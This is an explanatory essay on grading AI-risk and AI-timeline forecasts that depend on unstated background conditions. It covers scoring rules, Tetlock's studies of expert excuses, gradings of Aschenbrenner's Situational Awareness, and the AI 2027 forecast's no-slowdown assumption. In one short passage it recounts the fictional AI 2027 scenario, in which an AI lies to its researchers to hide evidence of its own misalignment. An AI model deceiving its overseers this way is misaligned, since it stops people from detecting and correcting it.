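# Grading AI risk forecasts that depend on unstated background conditions

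## How an unstated condition spoils a forecast's score

A forecast of AI risk is someone's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, such as killing a large share of humanity before 2100 or permanently taking control of the future away from people. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published such estimates for years. To grade a forecast, a grader waits for the date to pass, decides by rules fixed beforehand whether the event occurred (forecasters call this step resolution), and enters the probability and the outcome into a scoring formula.

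The grading procedure fails when a forecast depends on an unstated condition. A background condition is a state of the world that the forecast relies on and that could turn out false, and it is unstated if the forecaster never writes it down. For example, a forecaster may assume, without saying so, that AI companies will not race each other, meaning that they will not cut safety work to be first. If the companies do race, a grader cannot tell whether the forecaster misjudged the risk or was forecasting only for a world without a race.

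Many of the best-known forecasts circulate without a stated condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25% probability that something goes badly wrong on the scale of civilization. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Only the survey figure comes with a condition, which is that somebody develops AI able to outperform humans on all tasks. A reader of the list has to guess what Bengio and Amodei were assuming about governments or competitors.

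### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast averages over every way the background conditions could turn out. Some forecasters label it "all things considered". The philosopher Toby Ord gave estimates of this kind in his book *The Precipice*. They allow for people responding to rising risks, and Ord wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

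A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a named condition holds, written P(outcome | condition). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define it as a set of forecasts, one for each value the condition can take. Their example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's global temperature projections for different pollution scenarios. A branch is one value of the condition together with its forecast.

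The law of total probability connects the two kinds. With a race among developers as the condition, it reads:

P(catastrophe) = P(race) × P(catastrophe | race) + P(no race) × P(catastrophe | no race)

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a race has probability 0.6, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a race and 2% without one. The unconditional risk is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128, or 12.8%. A forecaster with these beliefs might assume there will be no race and publish 2% without saying so. That figure is correct for a world without a race, but it understates the unconditional risk by a factor of more than six because it omits the race scenario, which contributes 12 of the 12.8 percentage points.

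Another forecaster might publish the same 2% while believing that the risk is 2% whether or not anybody races. The two would give opposite advice about preventing a race, because the first expects it to reduce the risk from 12.8% to 2% (provided the race itself causes the difference) and the second expects it to achieve nothing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% about whether a given action would change the probability. They therefore want forecasts built around conditional questions. Businesses need such forecasts too. In an example from Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a company choosing between marketing campaigns has to know what sales would be under each.

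### What AI risk forecasts tend to take for granted

The usual hidden conditions are of four kinds: how developers behave, what governments do, how capabilities move, and whether some outside shock intervenes.

For developers, the unstated condition is mostly whether they race or pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower six months behind. It puts the probability of global catastrophe at 80% if they race, 29% if only the leader pauses and does so at the best moment, and 6.7% if both keep to a 24-month pause. The model's builders fitted it to chosen levels of hazard, so these figures are poor evidence of how dangerous racing is. But two people who accepted every assumption in the model could publish figures that differ by a factor of twelve, only because one had a race in mind and the other a mutual pause.

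Government action can move a figure nearly as far. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed and 40% under a safety-case regime, where developers must show that a system is safe before they go further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the same 75% and also tries 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The paper treats 25% as a cautious lower case, on the ground that a probability for full-speed development should be higher than an unconditional one. That is sound as long as full speed is the more dangerous branch, since an unconditional figure also counts the worlds in which somebody slows down. The model's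 gap between racing and following a common rule is 69 percentage points with 75% as the input, and 21 with 25%. Anyone who mistakes an unconditional estimate for a conditional one could be off by that much.

Forecasts of AI risk can depend on whether capabilities improve smoothly or suddenly. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its forecasters see roughly five times the probability of a global AI catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow. One person's estimates can also vary this way. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, guessed that there was about a 90% chance things would go well, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. His main reason was that he expected gradual progress, in which AI systems fail in small ways first and developers learn from the failures. If a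 system instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, though he said he endorsed that number even less than his others.

A grader would want to know how those numbers fit together, because the law of total probability gives different results depending on what the remaining 10% covers. If it is Shah's all-things-considered risk, he must have given a sudden jump a probability of no more than one in seven, since anything higher, multiplied by the 70% risk given a jump, would exceed 10%. If it covers only the gradual branch, and he had put a jump at 20%, his overall risk would have been 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 22%. The 90% was also conditional on no extra intervention from the people then working on the long-term future, and it covered only extinction through AI systems that optimize against humans. It also depended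 on how developers would behave. Shah doubted that competition would make companies press on despite safety failures, since extinction would hurt the winner too.

Much of his reasoning has stayed the same. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him on December 4, 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shah was leading work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. He still thought catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing harmful goals that nobody intended) was plausible but not the default, partly because he expected many of the problems to become visible in advance. He added that safety methods that work on systems too weak to take over will also have to work on systems strong enough to do so.

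The conditions that forecasters most easily forget are outside shocks, such as wars and pandemics, because they have nothing to do with AI. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) does state them. Its forecast of when AI will outdo the best human programmers, which concerns timing rather than risk, assumes no solar flare, pandemic, nuclear war or similar catastrophe, and no significant disruption of supply chains. It also assumes no slowdown by governments or AI developers.

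Four conditions with two possible values each produce sixteen combinations. Hardly anyone will give a probability for every combination, which is one innocent reason so many conditions go unstated.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

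Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance scores 0 if it doesn't happen and 1 if it does. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is again better, but the penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinitely bad score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that, among the large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

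Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Many natural formulas lack this property. One is the plain gap between probability and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes 12.8% expects a gap of 0.223 if they report 12.8%, but only 0.128 if they report 0%. Forecasters scored this way would do best to report 0% for every unlikely event. Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general requirement, in 1956.

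The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines, and *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sets it out. Let *q* be the probability that the forecaster really believes. By the forecaster's own lights, the score will be (1 − *f*)² with probability *q* and *f*² with probability 1 − *q*. So:

Expected score = *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*²

= *f*² − 2*qf* + *q*

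= (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the variance of the event. It does not depend on the report, so even a perfect forecaster incurs it. The term (*f* − *q*)² is zero when *f* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. If *q* instead stands for the true probability, the same formula gives the expected loss from any wrong report.

In the race example, *q* is 0.128. A forecaster who reports 12.8% has an expected Brier score of 0.128 × 0.872, or 0.1116. A forecaster who reports 2% has an expected score of 0.1116 + (0.128 − 0.02)², or 0.1233. The scoring rule works as intended here, since leaving the race out makes the expected score about 10% worse.

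A grader, however, sees only the outcome, not the expected score. If no catastrophe happens, the 2% report scores 0.0004 and the 12.8% report scores 0.0164, so the worse forecaster wins. With these numbers, that happens 87.2% of the time. If the catastrophe does happen, the scores are 0.9604 and 0.7604, and the better forecaster gains enough to offset about twelve quiet outcomes. Enough similar questions would reveal the better forecaster, but it would take about 150 independent ones before the expected difference between the two reached twice its standard error. No grader has that many independent questions about AI catastrophe, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the whole field. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be left to record the bad score, and graders could therefore only ever observe the outcome that favors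 the lowest forecast.

Changing the formula does not help much. With natural logarithms, the expected logarithmic score is 0.518 for the 2% report and 0.383 for the 12.8% report, where lower is better. The gap is proportionally far larger than under the original formula because the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes low probabilities for events that happen. If the event does not happen, the 2% report still scores better, at 0.020 against 0.137. Waghmare and Ziegel also warn that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

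When two forecasters each leave out a branch, the one who errs toward pessimism will usually look worse. Consider a forecaster who holds the same beliefs but silently assumes that there *will* be a race, and publishes 20%. The expected Brier score is 0.1168, better than the 0.1233 of the forecaster who silently assumed restraint and published 2%. Yet if the predicted event doesn't happen, the 20% report scores 0.04, a hundred times as bad as the 2% report.

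### What a grader can do when the condition fails

Suppose the developers do race, but the published 2% forecast relied on the unstated assumption that they would not. A grader can score the forecast as if it were unconditional, annul it, or correct it for the conditions that came about. Each choice uses different columns of the table below, which gives expected Brier scores for the race example.

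| Report | If developers race | If they do not | Averaged over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1924 | 0.0196 | 0.1233 |
| 12.8% | 0.1652 | 0.0313 | 0.1116 |
| 20% with a race, 2% without | 0.1600 | 0.0196 | 0.1038 |

Scoring the forecast as if it were unconditional rewards people who averaged over the possibility of a race before publishing, but it barely penalizes a forecaster who ignored the race if no catastrophe occurs. Even once a race is under way, the example gives an 80% chance of no catastrophe, in which case the 2% report scores a nearly perfect 0.0004. If the catastrophe does occur, the forecaster takes the full penalty and may object, correctly, that 2% was exactly right for the world it described, since the table shows that nobody does better than the 2% report without a race. The grader can answer that readers of a bare 2% could not know which world it described.

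Annulling a forecast means leaving it unscored because its condition did not occur, just as a bet can be called off and the stakes returned. Annulment rewards accuracy within the branch the forecaster chose to address and does not penalize silence about any other branch. In the example, a forecast that applies only without a race has a 40% chance of being scored. It does not cover the important outcomes, because about 94% of the total probability of catastrophe is in the race branch.

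Asking for both branches partly solves this problem. The grader scores whichever branch occurs and annuls the other, much as in the decision markets that Wang and Pfeiffer describe, where a company picks one of several actions and only the forecasts about that action can pay out. The forecaster still has reason to be honest about both branches as long as each has some chance of occurring and the forecast does not influence which one does. But if a question arises only once, such as whether AI companies race during a particular decade, the forecast for the branch that did not occur can never be checked against evidence, and the forecaster could have written anything there without changing the score.

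All of this assumes that the forecaster wrote the condition down at the start. Otherwise, the forecaster can wait for the outcome before deciding whether to mention it. Suppose the forecaster accepts the score whenever no catastrophe occurs, whether or not there was a race, but cites the race to void the forecast if a catastrophe follows one. The forecasts that still count then have an average Brier score of about 0.009, against 0.1116 for the honest forecast of 12.8%. A grader who accepts conditions after the fact will give the best scores to the forecasters who are best at excusing their misses.

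Correction for realised conditions means grading the forecast that the forecaster would have made if they had known which conditions would occur. It rewards a sound understanding of how the conditions bear on the outcome, but it doesn't penalise misjudging how likely the conditions were. In the example, the grader ignores the 2% and scores the 20%. A forecaster who thought a race only 5% likely, and therefore put the unconditional risk at 2.9%, would receive the same grade as one who thought a race 60% likely, although a government would have prepared very differently depending on which forecaster it listened to.

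Corrected scores also look better than they should when compared with ordinary ones. The bottom row of the table averages 0.1038, below the 0.1116 of an ideal unconditional forecast. The difference of 0.0078 comes entirely from learning whether there was a race, not from the forecaster's skill. A fair comparison has to apply the same correction to every forecaster.

Establishing the 20% is harder. If the forecaster wrote it down beforehand, the grader can use it. If the forecast came from an explicit model, the grader can rerun the model with the true inputs, as researchers have done with climate and epidemic projections. Otherwise, somebody has to supply the number after seeing the outcome, and nobody can refute a forecaster who says after a quiet race, "I would have told you 3%."

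Even with a model, the grader has to decide which inputs count as conditions. Ord, looking back at the estimates in his book, distinguishes two reasons why the risk from climate change now looks lower. People cut emissions below what business as usual would have produced, which reduced the risk. Researchers also found evidence that temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, in which case the risk had been lower all along. A grader can reasonably correct an old warming forecast for emissions if the forecaster assumed a path of emissions rather than predicting it. Correcting for sensitivity as well would remove the error that the grade is supposed to detect.

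## Political experts who cited a condition only after they were wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and questioned many of them again after the outcomes were known. Experts whose forecasts had failed often told him that their reasoning had been sound and that, for instance, a condition of the forecast had not been met or the predicted event had almost happened. He reported these explanations in papers from 1998 and 1999 and in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

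### What Tetlock asked

About 280 people, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made some 28,000 predictions, according to Dan Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an online debate about expert prediction. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, describes the usual question. Experts rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. On average the experts did barely better than someone who gave every outcome one chance in three, though they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

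These questions asked for unconditional forecasts, so an expert who was relying on a condition had no obvious place to put it.

Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, they estimated how likely it would be if their own understanding of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives how confident they should be in their own understanding after a surprise.

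Take a hypothetical Soviet specialist in 1988 who is 80% sure that hard-liners hold the real power in Moscow. The specialist gives liberalisation a 20% chance if that view is right and a 60% chance if a rival view is. When liberalisation comes, the specialist's confidence should become:

P(own view | liberalisation) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57

So it should fall from 80% to 57%. Few of Tetlock's experts moved that far. He divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. After a surprise, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins. In the Soviet example, a fox would stop at about 67% and a hedgehog at about 76%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

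In the 1999 paper, among experts who had been equally wrong, those who defended their forecasts strongly tended to keep their confidence, while those who offered little defence tended to lower it. The causation could run either way, because people who are sure of a view may look harder for reasons to keep it. Tetlock did find that experts who had been more confident at the start were more likely to use the defences.

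### The defences

Tetlock's 1999 paper identified five defences, and every one of them had some takers.

The excuse closest to the problem of unstated conditions is that the conditions for the forecast were never met. Winston Churchill used a version of it about the Gallipoli campaign, his disastrous attempt to force the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War. He insisted that the campaign would have succeeded if commanders had carried it out more resolutely. Policy forecasts are especially open to this excuse. Suppose an economist predicts that a trillion-dollar stimulus will end a recession, the legislature passes 800 billion, and the recession continues. The economist can say that nobody tried the policy. Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound that forecasters have a lot of "wiggle room" in such cases, and that experts in the book used it.

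An expert can also blame a shock from outside the theory, such as a war, a natural disaster or an assassination. The expert then argues that the theory described the forces at work correctly, but something it was not meant to cover overrode them. Lifland and Jurkovic include the same defence in their AI timelines forecast, but they stated it in advance.

Experts whose forecasts failed often replied that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. Some experts predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later said their forecast would have come true if the hard-liners' coup attempt in August 1991 had succeeded. Experts who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or harden tended to argue that it easily could have if two exceptional people, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, had not been in the key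 positions.

Forecasters can also say that the event is only late, and if they keep extending the deadline, no date can prove them wrong. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, treats this and the near miss as standard defenses for forecasters in trouble, since the event "either almost happened or will happen eventually".

The remaining defence is that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. If that were true, the same expert's successes would also be luck.

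None of these is illogical, and Tetlock was careful not to treat their use as proof of bias. His better evidence of bias comes from comparing them with how experts treated near misses in history. He asked specialists about events that could have gone differently, for example whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. Such a claim conflicts with the theory that other states always combine to stop a rising power, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Experts committed to the theory rejected the claim more often than others did. Most often they granted that the first step could have happened but said that history would soon have returned to its course.

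So experts gave a near miss much more weight when it excused a failed forecast than when it threatened their theory. This double standard was strongest in those who scored high on need for closure, a preference for quick, settled answers, which Tetlock measured with an eight-item questionnaire. He could not independently check which near misses were real. But an expert cannot easily believe both that history returns to its course after a disturbance and that two individuals changed the fate of South Africa.

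Public embarrassment doesn't explain much of this either. The economist Robin Hanson notes in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that the experts took part only after Tetlock promised them anonymity.

### When the defence is correct

A conditional forecast is not wrong when its condition fails. The economist John Cochrane argued in the Cato Unbound debate that most work in economics consists of such forecasts. Economists try to say what a tax or a tariff would do if a government adopted it. On this view, Tetlock tested his hedgehogs on the wrong task, because economists may do this work well even if they are poor at predicting next quarter's unemployment.

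Hanson answered that a researcher can test experts' conditional forecasts by discarding those whose conditions failed, though the study would then need many more forecasts to tell good experts from bad. Gardner and Tetlock agreed that Cochrane's idea deserved a test but doubted it, partly because they knew of almost no evidence that experts are better or worse at predicting changes of policy or regime than at predicting the results. An expert whose forecast depends on such a change has to predict both the change and its results.

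How much a failed condition should excuse can be worked out. Suppose the Soviet specialist's view only ever applied while the army obeyed the Party. On that view, liberalisation has a 5% chance if the army obeys and a 60% chance if it does not. The rival view gives 60% in both cases. The specialist thinks the army 73% likely to obey, whichever view is right. Averaging over the two cases returns the 20% from before:

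0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.60 ≈ 0.20

If liberalisation comes after the army has disobeyed, the specialist's confidence should stay at 80%, because both views gave that outcome a 60% chance. If the army obeyed and liberalisation came anyway, confidence should fall to 25%. The prescribed 57% is correct only for someone who doesn't know what the army did. A hedgehog whose confidence barely changes after a wrong forecast may therefore be reasoning well, provided the condition was real and did fail.

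### Tests for a legitimate condition

Four tests follow from this. They are not Tetlock's own, though his results bear on each of them.

*Did the forecaster write the condition down beforehand?* Memory is not a reliable substitute for a written record, because many of Tetlock's experts recalled having given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. An expert can therefore sincerely believe they had a condition in mind and still have invented it afterward. A general escape clause such as "all else equal" does not count as writing the condition down. *Forecasting tournaments* points out that this clause never holds outside a laboratory, so a forecaster who writes it can void any forecast.

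A third party can more or less check whether "the army obeys orders from the Party" held, but not whether "the reform is carried out properly" did, because the main sign that it wasn't tends to be that the reform failed.

*Did the forecaster give the condition a probability?* With the 73%, a reader can recover the unconditional forecast, and a grader can score the condition as a separate forecast. Without it, the specialist may have been describing a world that was never likely to exist. Most honest forecasters would fail this test, and failing only this one is a reason to grade the forecast as incomplete rather than to reject the condition.

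A genuine condition voids successes as well as misses. Suppose the specialist's view is right, and consider a hundred forecasts like the specialist's. The condition fails in about 27 of them. Around 16 of the 27 end in liberalisation, and the specialist will want to void those. The other 11 end in the predicted repression even though the army disobeyed, and they have to be voided too. Altogether, the condition would void about four-fifths of the specialist's misses and one-seventh of the successes. A grader should therefore expect forecasters to cite failed conditions more often after misses. That imbalance alone is not a sign of bad faith, but a long record in which no success is ever voided would be.

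The defense that a forecast was a near miss cannot pass these tests, because a near miss is not a condition. It may be a fair reason to be less surprised, and a forecaster who gave the event 70% doesn't need an excuse for one failure. The defense that the event is "only late" passes if the forecaster spread the probability over a range of dates from the start.

### The gradings of *Situational Awareness*

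Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, would arrive by 2027. He also predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters, a race between the United States and China, and a government takeover of AGI development, which he called "The Project". The predictions depend on one another, so people who have graded them one at a time have had to decide which conditions each one depends on.

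In June 2025, Nathan Delisle avoided most of the difficulty by checking Aschenbrenner's growth forecasts, which can be graded without settling whether anyone is racing. Aschenbrenner had expected computing power and better algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly tenfold annual growth together. Delisle found that pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend.

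Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation of Aschenbrenner's predictions in March 2026. In mid-2026 the maintainer of a public scorecard graded eight predictions, marking three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The two evaluators disagreed about Aschenbrenner's worst error. Harris thought it was revenue, because Aschenbrenner had predicted sales at an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure Harris could find was $60 billion. One reader objected that this was within a factor of two with months still to go, and Harris conceded that the score was a bit harsh. Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) counted $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July. If their combined sales are the right measure, it would be fair to defend the prediction as "only late", but it would hardly need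 that defence because sales reached the predicted level at about the predicted time.

The only prediction marked "wrong" on the scorecard was that openly released models would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting lead. The unstated condition was that the companies would keep their algorithms secret. Aschenbrenner urged them to lock down their algorithms and model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and a defender could say that they never did, so the forecast never applied. The maintainer considered a related excuse, that rivals had copied American models by training on their outputs, and rejected it, reasoning that an advantage so easy to copy was never a lasting one.

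That seems right for the prediction as the maintainer read it. Secrecy does poorly on the tests for a condition. Aschenbrenner put it in writing, but as advice, so it is unclear whether the forecast depended on anyone taking it. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether secrecy was kept. One of Harris's readers took the lack of any known state theft of model weights as evidence against the essay, and another doubted that evidence of a theft would have surfaced yet. None of the gradings includes a probability for secrecy.

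Aschenbrenner could also be read more narrowly, as claiming only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which has been true. The maintainer chose the broader reading, explaining that the essay's policy advice depends on it. The maintainer also decided in advance to reverse the verdict if open models trailed closed ones by more than about 18 months for two generations. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap at about three months in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", so the verdict has not changed.

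The race with China was harder to grade. Harris's first version said little about it, and a reader objected that it was the essay's main crux and that no such race was visible. Another replied that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour, but saw little sign of a large state-backed push and noted that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips. Harris then added a section on the subject. The two readers hardly disagreed about the facts, but whether the condition held depends on what counts as a race. It held if a race means that Chinese models are close behind American ones, but by the spring of 2026 it had not held if a race means that the Chinese state is committing vast resources to getting there first.

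The choice will matter when graders score Aschenbrenner's prediction of The Project, a formal government programme he expected by 2027 or 2028, largely because of the race. The scorecard leaves that prediction open. If no programme appears, a grader who thinks there was no race could annul the forecast, while one who thinks there was would mark it wrong. Graders will face the same choice with Aschenbrenner's claims about superintelligence and military advantage in the 2030s, because The Project is a background condition for them.

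Agreement between the two broader gradings is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's model Claude did the substantive analysis for Harris and much of the research for the scorecard, and the scorecard's maintainer had read Harris's evaluation. Harris and the maintainer both gave Aschenbrenner credit for successes without asking whether the conditions behind them had held. The scorecard may well be right that the surge in AI investment is his most clearly vindicated claim, but anyone who later excuses the absence of the Project because the race never came would also have to say whether the investment forecast assumed a race.

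## The AI 2027 forecast and its assumption of no slowdown

Aschenbrenner's graders had to infer his assumptions. AI 2027 did state its main condition in April 2025, that nobody would deliberately slow AI development, but it did so in a technical supplement, and most readers saw only the accompanying story. In August 2026, its forecasters also acknowledged that they had been unclear about whether their own dates depended on this condition.

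### The story and the technical forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its programming and then its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and said its goal was "predictive accuracy".

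At the branch point in AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have found that their AI lied to them about work that could have exposed its misalignment, and the news has leaked. The company can go back to a less capable model or continue at full speed, with China only a few months behind. AI 2027 includes an ending for each choice. Even the slowdown ending relies on nobody having slowed development earlier, because AI has already taken over OpenBrain's programming by the time the story splits.

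The technical forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic covers one step in the AI 2027 scenario, the arrival of a "superhuman coder" inside the leading company. With such a system, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The forecast can come true even if the company never releases the system. It begins by stating that it assumes no slowdowns, catastrophes or supply disruptions.

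Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The first extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. The second estimates when AI will master a set of AI research exercises, then adds time for each remaining gap between those exercises and real work. Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second.

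### How the conditions went missing

The technical forecast states its conditions inconsistently. Lifland and Jurkovic repeat the assumptions about catastrophes and slowdowns when they explain the method based on gaps, but leave out the one about supply chains. They then offer an "all-things-considered" forecast that also accounts for geopolitics and macroeconomics. Such a forecast would have to allow for a government slowdown, which the opening conditions rule out. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, and a grader cannot tell from the text whether it depends on the opening conditions.

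Readers of the story had less information. Its introduction presents the scenario as the group's best guess without mentioning any of the conditions, and its title gives only a year.

The year 2027 also caused confusion, because it could be the most likely year for the event (the mode), the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened (the median), or the year in which the story is set. The mode and the median differ when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

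Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline in AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, as co-author Scott Alexander told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In November 2025 the group added a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year, or mode, and that the medians were somewhat later.

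AI 2027 may also move too fast because it was written forward one period at a time. Picking the most likely next step each time can give an end date earlier than the most likely one. For example, two stages might each take one year with probability 0.4, two years with probability 0.3 and three years with probability 0.3. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage gets a total of two years, which has a probability of only 0.16. The most likely total is four years, with probability 0.33.

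In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project complained about articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. It said some of them implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027, and some compared the old mode with a newer figure closer to a median. The complaint was fair, although Kokotajlo had changed his mind: his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. An article that compared the story's 2027 with the new median would have shown a delay of more than three years.

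None of the misunderstandings on the group's list concerned the no-slowdown condition. The same post described the all-things-considered forecasts as predictions of what will happen in the world, which would make them unconditional. Seven months later, the AI Futures Project corrected this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasters adjusted for non-technological slowdowns, but they "hadn't thought much about this", and some had assumed the opposite. From then on, their dates would be conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible.

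### What the conditions were worth

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the technical forecast, did something rare by giving figures both with and without the conditions. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch reported that the company's median date for a superhuman coder was January 2032 within the model and November 2033 all things considered. He described the gap as about a year, but it is 22 months.

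The stated conditions account for only part of that 22-month gap if all three of Schwarz's main reasons for the later date contribute to it. The first is that governments might intervene or a geopolitical crisis might break out, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the forecast's conditions plainly exclude both. The second is that AI companies might stumble, for example by losing a lawsuit, and the third is that they might not make superhuman coders their top priority. Neither of the last two is a slowdown in the ordinary sense.

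Lifland's all-things-considered median was also more than a year later than the model's, but he has said this was mostly to allow for the model being flawed or incomplete.

A shift in the median also says little about how likely a slowdown is. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by January 2032 and a 57% chance by November 2033. Let *p* be the chance of an interruption long enough to postpone the coder beyond that second date. The all-things-considered median falls in November 2033 if:

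(1 − *p*) × 0.57 = 0.50, so *p* ≈ 0.12

The 57% is hypothetical, but with a curve that flat, a one-in-eight chance of a long interruption would account for all 22 months. The same chance of interruption would barely affect a forecast for 2027. If the model gave a 20% chance by the end of that year, the adjusted figure would be at least 17.6%. So when the forecasters wrote the condition down, it probably changed the 2027 forecast by only a few percentage points.

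The technical disagreements were larger. FutureSearch allowed 8 months more than Lifland and Jurkovic for AI to handle large codebases, 14 more for it to work without outside feedback, 7 more for cost and speed, and 10 more for unforeseen gaps. These differences total 39 months at the 2024 rate of progress, but would take less calendar time if AI speeds up its own development. A programming error also shifted the median by about nine months. The forecasters reported in December 2025 that it had exaggerated how much AI would help with research on the way to the superhuman coder.

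### The February 2026 grading

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared real events with the AI 2027 scenario using a measure they call the pace of progress. A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. They put the aggregate pace at about 65%.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error.

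The aggregate depends on how a grader averages these items. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, they got between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual items gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the items concern computing power, where progress mostly kept pace with the forecast. They preferred categories because they see computing power as less central to the uncertainty about when AI reaches a given capability. Their argument is reasonable, and averaging by category made their own forecast look less accurate.

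A formula from the group's August update converts each pace into a date for the full automation of coding, which the story places at the start of 2027:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

| Averaging | Pace | Automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | Spring 2028 |
| Headline aggregate | 65% | End of 2027 |
| Mean of individual items | 75% | Mid-2027 |
| Median of individual items | 84% | Spring 2027 |

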